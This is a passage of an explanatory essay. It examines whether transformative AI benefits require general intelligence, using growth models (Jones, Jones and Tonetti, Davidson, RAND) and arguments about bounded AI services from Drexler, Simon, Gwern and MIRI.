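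In the 1960s, William Baumol described how weak links affect a whole economy. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet as they did in Mozart's day, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Musicians still have to be paid more over time, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Activities that are hard to improve therefore take up a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this idea to AI and suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

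The argument is weaker where people can find a substitute. Recordings, for instance, let millions of people hear a quartet without hiring one. But computers seem to fit the pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would probably spend a growing share of their money on it.

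### A model of research

Benjamin Jones, whose tenfold threshold for transformative AI appeared at the start, built a model of research with weak links. Its central equation is

$$\dot Z = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart condition, and Ż is how fast it improves. r(j) is the amount of work done on research task j, and the part in brackets averages this over all the tasks. The bottleneck parameter θ sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average and there are no bottlenecks. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, and lower values make the tasks with the least work done matter even more. φ allows progress to get easier or harder as it accumulates, and ζ is a constant.

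People can do every task in the model, and machines can do some of them. These machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and θ.

Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in official figures, so Jones assumes that machines account for the other third. With θ = −1, making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do makes progress 2.25 times as fast. Progress becomes 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks no longer slow it down. The laboratory can also move the money it was spending on machines to the human tasks, which gives it 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplying the two gives 2.25.

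Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over work that people do now. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With infinitely good machines, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\rho\right)^{-2}$$

The table shows this limit for different values. The last column uses Jones's full formula, assuming machines do half of all research tasks at the start.

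| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Gain with infinitely good machines | Improvement in machines needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | 116 times |
| 80% | 56 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 6.4 times |
| 100% | No limit | 4.4 times |

A tenfold gain therefore becomes possible only when AI takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, machines that take over more tasks don't have to be nearly as good. At 80% of human tasks, they need only about a tenth of the improvement they need at 60%.

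How much progress speeds up also depends on how good the machines are. If machines took over every human task but were no better than they are now, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they were only just worth using instead of people, taking over the remaining tasks would not speed up progress at all.

The gains are also smaller if AI does only some of the machine tasks. If it does half, and telescopes, particle accelerators and other equipment do the rest, making the AI infinitely good raises progress by 44% instead of 125%. All these figures are immediate gains per dollar spent. If progress gets harder as it accumulates, the gain shrinks over time.

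Jones uses the model to assess Amodei's "country of geniuses". With θ = −1, millions of brilliant AI researchers would bring a tenfold acceleration only if computers could do more than about half of human research tasks. That seems much more likely in pure mathematics or software design than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

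The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated how the impact of a team's work depended on its members' records in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a team's results depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

Jones uses this evidence about people working together to predict what happens when people work with machines, and argues that the same principles apply. But a weak colleague may hold back a paper in a different way from a slow experiment, and teams can rearrange their work when they get a powerful new tool.

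Jones also gives examples of spectacular improvements that had modest effects. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, but economics has not advanced by anything close to that factor. AlphaFold vastly sped up one part of drug design without making the whole process much faster. These examples make it hard to believe that research has no bottlenecks, but they cannot show whether θ is −0.5, −1 or −2. The same formula shows that this difference is important.

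| θ | Gain from infinitely good machines at today's machine tasks | Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 68% |

The threshold of about half is therefore only a rough guide, and different fields could have very different thresholds.

Jones suggests measuring these quantities with AI benchmarks that divide research into its parts. One example, PaperBench, breaks the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI completed 21% of the work. A similar test in medicine would have to include laboratory work as well as coding. Researchers would also need to vary how well each task is done and measure how much the final result changes.

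### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used a similar model to work out how much automation contributed to past growth in the US. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and the economy needs every task. They express the strength of bottlenecks as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is related to θ by

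$$\theta = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Their main value for σ is 0.3, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3. This implies a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones estimated for research. They chose this value partly because many studies find that machines and labour are poor substitutes.

The automation estimates come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period and classified which ones machines were doing in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

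Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They calculate that if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened.

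The reason is Baumol's problem. As machines got better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. In the calculation, the share of income going to machines and other capital falls almost to zero, compared with an actual share of 42% in 2023. The economy would have depended almost entirely on tasks that people were getting better at slowly, if at all.

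The exact figure is uncertain. The loss falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The result depends even more on the estimates from ChatGPT. If automation happened at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main result largely disappears. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and the paper preliminary.

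If the result is roughly right, it gives some support to defenders of narrow tools. Nearly all the machines that took over tasks in those decades were specialised, such as combine harvesters, welding robots and payroll programs, but together they covered much more of the economy than any one of them could. This took seventy years, however, and growth did not speed up. The history shows that narrow machines can extend automation a long way, but not that they can do it as fast as Amodei envisages.

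### What if AI did all the desk work?

Jones and Tonetti also calculated the immediate effect of making one part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP, total output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by only about 2%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and for an unlimited supply of that, the formula gives a gain of 50% with σ at 0.5 and slightly under 20% with their preferred value of 0.3.

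These numbers are surprisingly small for infinite productivity, partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Some of the people freed from desk work would presumably move into other jobs. The calculation also leaves out new ideas. If AI did all cognitive work, it would do much of the world's research, including research on how to automate the remaining tasks.

To include those effects, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to their model. Better ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks and raise output, and the extra output can fund more research. They ran the model with two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

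In the slower projection, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the faster projection, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, the equations give infinite income before 2060, which is impossible, so they must stop applying before that point.

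The figures are still changing. A January draft by Jones and Tonetti put the gain in the slower projection at 19% by 2060. Charles Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth in the faster projection reaching 13%.

The difference between the projections depends mainly on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback with a number that is approximately

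$$\Phi \approx \frac{h+x/(1-\sigma)}{g}$$

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, but if Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5%, g at 3% and σ at 0.3. With these values, Φ is about 1 if machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, as in the slower projection, and about 2 if they take over 4%, as in the faster one.

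They also tested what happens if machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, because the economy can improve only as fast as people do. But in the slower projection this makes no visible difference for about 75 years. So if AI follows the historical pattern, whether it ever becomes fully general hardly matters for growth this century. In the faster projection, it matters within a few decades.

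### Can feedback overcome the bottlenecks?

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get much faster growth by modelling how research fields help one another. For example, better chips make it easier to develop better software, which can help engineers design the next chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

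A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose AI takes a year to double its own abilities, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take

$$\frac{1}{1-0.7}\approx 3.3\text{ years}$$

If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, AI would keep improving, but more and more slowly. The outcome depends on whether the gains from better AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

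Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI progress. They assume that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and growth in the simulation still becomes infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The two groups disagree mostly about that condition. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when machines take over tasks quickly. Their slower projection uses the pace of the past seventy years, while Davidson and colleagues use recent progress in AI. Recent trends are probably more relevant to software, where AI has advanced extremely quickly, but they are weaker evidence about how fast machines will take over nursing or building work.

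The simulation requires AI to do all of software research but, at first, very little else. An AI that could do only software research might count as narrow, although Epoch AI's list of tasks at a leading AI company suggests it would need quite a wide range of skills. It would also have to help automate other fields before it could bring most of the benefits people hope for.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the January draft by Jones and Tonetti more directly. Coey accepts the draft's model as a good account of past automation, but argues that almost nothing in it is specific to AI. For instance, it treats all ideas as one stock, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Davidson and colleagues partly address this by modelling separate research sectors.

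Coey also argues that companies will aim their research at bottlenecks because removing one is profitable. That is plausible, but companies had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so their historical figures should already reflect some of its effect. To change the forecast, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they were in the past. Coey suggests that AI could do this by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would make ideas easier to find.

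Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since companies can increase their number much faster than the human population grows. Jones and Tonetti's equations already allow machines to replace people completely at a task, and a digital worker is in effect such a machine. But digital workers might change how fast this happens. If one system can learn hundreds of jobs, machines may take over far more than 4% of the remaining human tasks each year.

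Coey's last objection, which is especially relevant to tools, is that either a person or a machine does each task in Jones and Tonetti's model, but people often use AI to help them do a task better. For example, an electrician might still have to rewire a building by hand but find the faults much faster with AI. Dividing the task into smaller ones would capture part of this gain, but not if the person and the machine have to work on the same step.

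In Benjamin Jones's formula, once machines are infinitely good at their own tasks, the rate of progress rises in proportion to people's productivity at the rest. Tools that made researchers about 4.4 times as productive at those remaining tasks would therefore turn the 2.25-fold gain into a tenfold one, reaching the threshold without AI taking over any more tasks or replacing scientists. That increase in productivity would be enormous for work such as handling animals or running trials.

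### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND compares tools and agents more explicitly by simulating an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker, including researchers, and companies can make more AI workers by buying computing equipment.

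The main difference is in how research grows. If L is the number of human researchers and N the number of AI researchers, the total research effort in each scenario is

$$R_{\text{tool}}=(1+a)L \qquad\qquad R_{\text{agent}}=L+bN$$

In Tool World, a is the boost that AI gives each researcher, which Sytsma varies from 10% to 90%. This boost raises research output, but the number of researchers still grows slowly. In Agent World, b is how productive an AI researcher is compared with a person. The number of AI researchers, N, can grow very quickly because investment keeps adding computers, and their price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor.

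Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy by 2045, but a few runs with extremely fast growth raise this average a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, in which the AI agents were inefficient and had little computing power.

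The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether tools are enough. Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising, because the model ties Tool World to human population growth by definition. Tools in the model cannot take over production tasks, although ordinary machines have done so for centuries. A welding robot that worked without a person would not fit into Tool World, even though its abilities are very narrow.

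Agent World is just as extreme in the other direction. In it, AI can replace people at everything, with no weak links between physical and mental work, and the transition causes no disruption. The scenarios also combine two separate distinctions, because the systems in Tool World are both narrow and used by people, while those in Agent World are both general and able to work alone. Neither scenario clearly covers a group of narrow agents or a scientist directing a general-purpose model.

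Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when AI makes up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but over 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 when AI makes up more than 90%. The larger share brings faster growth mainly because it involves far more researchers. If the number of human researchers stays the same, a 25% share means one AI researcher for every three people, while a 90% share means nine for every person. So although the result seems to support the idea that partial automation achieves little, the difference has little to do with bottlenecks, because people and AI can fully replace each other in the model.

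Sytsma also estimates that, to make up for the output lost through 2045, Tool World would have to bring other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The growth gap in the simulation is one estimate of what Aguirre calls the "real cost" of doing without AGI, but it is probably too high, because useful tools could do much more than Tool World allows.

### One general system or many narrow ones

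The models by Benjamin Jones and by Jones and Tonetti show that progress depends on how many tasks machines can do, but not that one machine has to do them all. Benjamin Jones's equations give each task its own level of machine productivity, so they apply equally to a laboratory with a thousand specialised tools and to one with a single artificial scientist. If both cover the same tasks equally well at the same cost, progress is equally fast.

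A general system would have an advantage if narrow tools left more work for people. Benjamin Jones notes that new tools can themselves create new tasks for people. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the work but people still do a large share of it.

The formula shows how much such extra work could reduce the gain. Suppose narrow tools did 90% of human research tasks, but choosing between the tools, moving data and checking results created new work equal to 10% of the original total. People would then have twice as much left to do, and the largest possible gain would fall from 225 times to 56 times, still far above the tenfold threshold. But if the tools did only 60% of the tasks and created the same amount of new work, the limit would fall from 14 times to nine, just below the threshold. A general system might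 avoid much of this extra work. It could also cover many small tasks more cheaply if nobody had to build a separate tool for each one.

Physical work limits a general system too. If half of the human tasks in a field were physical and no robot could do them, even infinitely intelligent AI could speed up progress by a factor of at most nine with θ = −1. Narrow tools that covered all the other tasks would face the same limit. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones expects that doing everything people can do would take advanced robots as well as AI, and that large gains will come only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

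How soon that happens depends partly on robots. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to this expectation. After that, energy and other resources might still limit growth, but a shortage of human labour mostly would not. The post cites AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and some early successes in robot dexterity. This evidence makes capable robots plausible, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they will be widely available within four years.

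Robots would not remove every physical bottleneck, either. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory can get more of a slow task done by spending more on it, but in practice the money pays for more trials without making each one shorter. An AI that did everything else instantly could still produce many more drugs worth testing, so medicine as a whole could speed up much more than the development of any one drug. Amdahl's law is therefore more useful for estimating how long a patient must wait for a particular treatment, while Jones's model is more useful for estimating how much progress a field makes for the money it spends.

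Progress also depends on how many fields have to improve. Benjamin Jones points out that bottlenecks are probably nested, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Health is similar, since a person saved from heart disease can still develop cancer or dementia. One narrow tool could transform the treatment of one disease, but a large increase in healthy lifespan would require many such tools or a system with much broader abilities.

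## Building broad ability out of many bounded AI systems

In Benjamin Jones's model, a thousand specialised tools can replace one artificial scientist only if they do the same tasks equally well and at the same cost. That condition is demanding, because someone would have to build the tools, find the right one for each job and combine their results. Research communities manage this with people, all of whom have general intelligence. The case against needing AGI would be much stronger if bounded AI systems could do it too.

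### Comprehensive AI services

The most developed plan of this kind is comprehensive AI services, which Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed as an alternative to building AGI. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The plan works roughly as follows:

1. Developers build systems for particular tasks, such as translating text or recognising images. Broader services call on narrower ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, combines separate components for speech, vision and planning.
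2. Other services create new services. They interpret what a user is asking for, propose a design, build it, test it and improve it once people have used it.
3. Developing AI is itself a collection of tasks, so AI gradually takes over those as well. The technology improves faster and faster, although no program has to rewrite itself.
4. People choose the goals. A system that could make excellent decisions could instead offer people a set of excellent options.

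Without the second step, the plan would produce only a large collection of software for tasks that somebody had foreseen. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection that could build the systems it lacked would have that ability even if no single system in it did.

The third step assumes that AI will become able to automate every human task. The plan is therefore more useful as a guide to organising such abilities than as evidence that narrow systems can have them.

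Drexler also argues that AGI agents would add little value. People want particular services, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability, so there is little reason to combine all abilities in one system. Customers will keep wanting new services, but developers can use separate systems to create them. He still expects people to build AGI unless someone prevents it, because so many want to.

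Engineering design shows how bounded AI systems might work together. Suppose an engineer wants a new pump. One system discusses the request with the engineer and turns it into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification, asking the engineer about anything unclear. The core process then proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A library keeps good designs for reuse, and experience with finished pumps improves later designs. Human engineers divide the work in much the same way, and an AGI would still have to do all these steps internally.

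The approach suits pumps because engineers can simulate them. Nobody can simulate a patient well enough to replace a clinical trial, so a medical version would have to wait for experiments instead of running a simulation. Drexler lists jobs in biomedical research, from developing techniques to allocating money and reviewing proposals, and finds it hard to imagine developers treating them all as one task for one system to learn. Seven years later, general-purpose models attempt many of these jobs, though not the physical ones.

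### Finding the right tool

A collection of thousands of tools is useful only if each job reaches a suitable one. Drexler suggests using embeddings, the lists of numbers that the materials-science network learned for words. A system would give every task and every tool such a list, arranged so that a task lies close to the tools that can do it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

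$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{t\cdot s}{\|t\|\,\|s\|}$$

Here t is the task's list and s is the tool's. If none of the numbers are negative, the result ranges from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for lists whose numbers are in the same proportions. Suppose three numbers record how much a job involves images, text and biology, and that outlining cells in microscope pictures gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.8).

| Tool | Its numbers | Similarity to the task |
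|---|---|---|
| Program that outlines cells | (1, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| Face recogniser | (1, 0, 0) | 0.74 |
| Translator | (0, 1, 0) | 0.08 |

These numbers are invented, and real systems learn much longer lists from data. Searching them is fast. Drexler cites a method that could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds, and that the online retailer Alibaba used to choose recommendations from billions of products.

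In this picture, each tool covers part of a space of possible tasks. A task that no tool covers goes to a slower service that trains a new tool. If that fails, the task goes to an even slower service that researches how to build such a tool.

This is a plausible way to match a clearly described job to an existing tool, but it helps less when the hard part is describing the job. Distances learned from familiar tasks could also be misleading for an unfamiliar one.

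### Why stable parts help

In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) used a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain the advantage of building things from modules. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and both have to stop whenever a customer telephones. When Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies, and an interruption ruins only the one he is working on.

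If p is the chance of an interruption while adding any one part, the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of k parts is

$$S_k=\frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

With p at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,174, so Hora works nearly 2,000 times as fast. *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (Caulfield, 2016) quotes the original answer, 4,000 times. Saltzer's notes on teaching the parable and its source paper (*Suggestions for classroom discussion of*, 1996) credit Nancy Lynch with noticing the error in that answer and give the corrected calculation.

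Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often work is interrupted. If p falls to 0.1%, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. With no interruptions, Hora would be slightly slower, because joining the groups adds 110 steps. So modules help most when workers are unreliable, and an AI that rarely made mistakes would gain much less from them.

Research also has stable parts. An intermediate result that a proof checker has accepted stays proved even if the rest of the proof fails. The prediction that Tmem81 binds to two other sperm proteins was useful to biologists who never worked with the software's internals.

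Finding good parts is harder than the parable suggests. Caulfield points out that Hora would do little better than Tempus if he grouped the pieces wrongly. A good part has to be useful now and easy to build into something else. Universities that shared lecture slides as PDF files met only the first condition, because other teachers could read the slides but not easily adapt them. Saltzer adds that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

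### What handovers cost

Suppose a project passes through 20 tools in turn, each tool gets its step right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The project succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

This is the same multiplication as in Kremer's O-ring model. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each tool would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

A single general system that took the same 20 steps with the same reliability would also fail almost two-thirds of the time, so this calculation alone doesn't count against narrow tools. Narrow tools are at a disadvantage when the handovers between them also fail. One program might send a length in millimetres to another that expects inches, or leave out a warning that a prediction is doubtful. If each of the 19 handovers works 98% of the time, the chain's chance of success falls from 36% to about 24%.

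Checks between the steps can repair much of the damage. Suppose a check catches a share c of each tool's wrong results and never rejects a right one, and that the tool then makes a fresh attempt. If r is the tool's reliability, the chance that all 20 steps end up right is

$$\left(\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-c)}\right)^{20}$$

With r at 95% and perfect handovers, this gives:

| Share of mistakes caught | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
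|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A good check makes each step as stable as one of Hora's groups. But the formula assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, and a tool may repeat its mistake, as the OPERA experiment did because of a loose cable. In biology, the check may also be an experiment that takes months.

Some mistakes appear only when the parts come together. Simon thought that complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that most of what matters happens within the parts and relatively little between them. Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, called this "a little optimistic", because the effects of links between parts are hard to predict. For example, a program that optimised only how tightly the drug rentosertib bound to its target could not have detected that liver samples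 broke down the early versions. Insilico's researchers tested for this because they already knew that drugs often fail this way.

### Who divides up the problem?

A collection of narrow AI tools needs a router to split a problem into parts, send each part to a suitable tool and detect when the answers don't fit together. If the router has to understand all the parts, then the collection contains a general intelligence that uses the narrow tools.

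Drexler replies that coordination is a separate job that requires little of the specialists' knowledge. The manager of a chemical company has to coordinate chemists, engineers and accountants but does not need to be all three. Software can divide labour as well. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues built a translation system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts had identical designs but specialised during training in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The component that chose between them did not have to do their work. However, it had the advantage of being trained with the experts on a single task with a clear score.

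Delegation can also reduce how much information any one router needs. Saltzer describes how every computer on the internet can have a unique name without a central office assigning them all. One organisation created the ending "edu" and let someone else assign names within it. MIT received "mit.edu" and let its laboratories choose the rest. By 2003 this kind of system covered some 450 million computers. But its designers had decided in advance how to divide up the names, and nobody has done that for a new research problem.

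So the router objection is fairly weak for familiar kinds of work and much stronger for unfamiliar ones. Suppose researchers want to find out why some patients do not respond to a drug. Deciding what jobs this involves is a large part of formulating the problem, and the answer may change after one surprising result. People can do this, and general-purpose models increasingly help. Google's co-scientist, for example, uses copies of one broad model for all its roles. If a router needs a model like that, strictly narrow systems are not enough. But a router can have wide knowledge without being an expert in every field or working unsupervised, so needing a broad router does not mean needing AGI.

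### Why one broad model can be cheaper

Drexler's plan for comprehensive AI services appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described its language model GPT-2. He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Developers have since found that they can train one large model on varied material and then adapt it to many tasks with little further training.

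If training a separate tool for each task costs c, a broad model costs F, and adapting it to each task costs a, the broad model is cheaper once the number of tasks n is large enough:

$$n>\frac{F}{c-a}$$

Suppose a separate tool for each task costs $10 million, while a broad model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 million. The broad model costs less in total once there are at least 112 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $2 billion, compared with $10 billion for separate tools. Companies using separate tools automate tasks one after another, as each becomes worth the expense, whereas a broad model may make many tasks cheap to automate at about the same time, including rare ones that would never have justified their own tool.

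This is a serious problem for anyone who expects thousands of separately trained tools to cover the many uncommon tasks in research. He has since accepted that language models significantly weaken the argument that general systems are needlessly complex, though he doesn't think they refute it.

Specialisation still has advantages after training. A large model usually costs more to run than a small one, so a company that translates millions of documents has good reason to make a smaller version that only translates. The saving from breadth also depends on how much the tasks have in common. DeepMind did well by building AlphaFold only for proteins.

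The original plan limited each service's job but allowed it broad knowledge. Drexler imagined a translation service that knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology but used it only to translate. Today's language models can fill such roles, although a model that can switch to another job when a user asks is not narrow in the strict sense. The falling cost of breadth therefore weakens Yampolskiy's defence of narrow AI more than it weakens the case for bounded services.

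### Would agents displace tools?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even good tools will lose out to systems that act by themselves, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed of trading. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. A driver who uses a map program, for example, would often prefer to arrive without driving.

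The other part of the argument is that agents can be more capable than tools, because they can choose what to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to do next. A medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can stop once the answer is clear, instead of continuing to a fixed end. Gwern notes that experiments that concentrate on whatever is hardest to measure can be 50% more efficient than ones that divide their effort equally. An agent can also do what a tool does by choosing not to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

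Companies may well prefer agents for economic reasons, which makes a future that relies on tools less likely unless laws or customers favour one. That preference would not show that agents are necessary, since people with tools might have found the same cures. Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and trading, but expects them to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more. Much of medicine is slow enough for people to keep making the decisions. A committee that took two weeks to choose a drug for a 52-week trial would add about 4% to the time. People could not approve every reaction in an automated laboratory that runs thousands a day, but they could approve each batch.

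The argument about ability is more directly relevant to what tools can achieve, but the agents it supports can be very narrow. A program that uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next temperature and then runs the test chooses its own data, yet it works only with temperatures and yields. A collection of bounded systems could include many such agents.

### Does a better medical AI become a general one?

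If a system had to become general before it could cure major diseases, building it for medicine alone would only delay the arrival of general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argues in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) that a system will eventually become smarter in general if it keeps getting better at medicine. MIRI's reasoning is that medical facts reflect a larger world, so a system cannot keep improving at medicine without starting to work out what that world is like.

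But MIRI also describes a project that it thinks might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before any warning sign appeared. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate their findings into a special-purpose language, leaving out human psychology, programming and AI research. Developers would train a second system on the translated findings alone and stop at the first sign of danger. MIRI still calls such a project extremely dangerous and advises against it.

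Convergence could therefore be real without making general intelligence necessary, if the cures come before the general abilities. MIRI says only that this order is possible, and even then it expects the system to need fairly general powers of prediction and planning. The filtering would also keep out useful ideas from other fields. Doctors borrowed image-sharpening algorithms from astronomers, and a system that had seen only medical findings would have had to invent them.

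Drexler expects improvement to have nearly the opposite effect. The harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less computing power it can use for anything else. A Go program, for example, can play superbly without knowing that Go is a game. Both views may be right about different tasks. Knowledge of physics, statistics and human behaviour is useful in medicine, so optimisation would not remove it from a system responsible for the whole field. The same knowledge is much less useful for predicting how two proteins fit together. That favours many small medical tools over one large medical system, although using many tools requires more handovers.

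### Is the whole collection a general intelligence?

Drexler says a collection of bounded AI systems can be general, and he treats the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Such a collection would qualify if it could quickly build the tools it lacked. A fixed set of tools would not, because it might cover every task on a list and still fail at the first unfamiliar one.

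Anyone who offers the complete collection of bounded systems as proof that general intelligence is unnecessary is therefore partly arguing about whether to call the collection general. It would still differ in practice from a single general system, because people could test or replace one part without rebuilding the rest, and no part would need goals beyond its own task. If the collection counts as general, the claim that the largest benefits need general intelligence is easier to defend, but the claim no longer implies that anyone has to build a single autonomous machine.

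A transformative benefit in one field would not require a collection of bounded systems that covers every field. In Jones's model, good enough machines could make cancer research ten times faster while people still did a fifth of the tasks they do now. A collection that did the other four-fifths might be unable to write a contract or plan a railway, so there would be little reason to call it general. It is much less certain that bounded tools could take over those tasks without a broad model to connect them and handle the rare ones.

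## Tasks once thought to need general intelligence

Researchers have argued since at least 1960 that some tasks, such as translating well and playing champion-level chess, require something close to a human mind. Machines have since mastered most of these tasks, so the predictions can be compared with what happened, including whether the systems that succeeded were narrow or broad.

### What "AI-complete" means

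A task is AI-complete if solving it would require, or amount to, general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s. In 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples, because the amount of context they seemed to need had defeated every attempt to solve them.

The term "AI-complete" is modelled on "NP-complete". NP is roughly the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as a very large sudoku. An NP-complete problem belongs to NP, and a program can quickly convert every other NP problem into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every NP problem quickly. By analogy, a machine that solved one AI-complete task could solve the rest.

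In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to turn this analogy into a definition. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes any question as text and returns the best answer any human could give. An AI problem is one the oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if a program can quickly convert every other AI problem into it.

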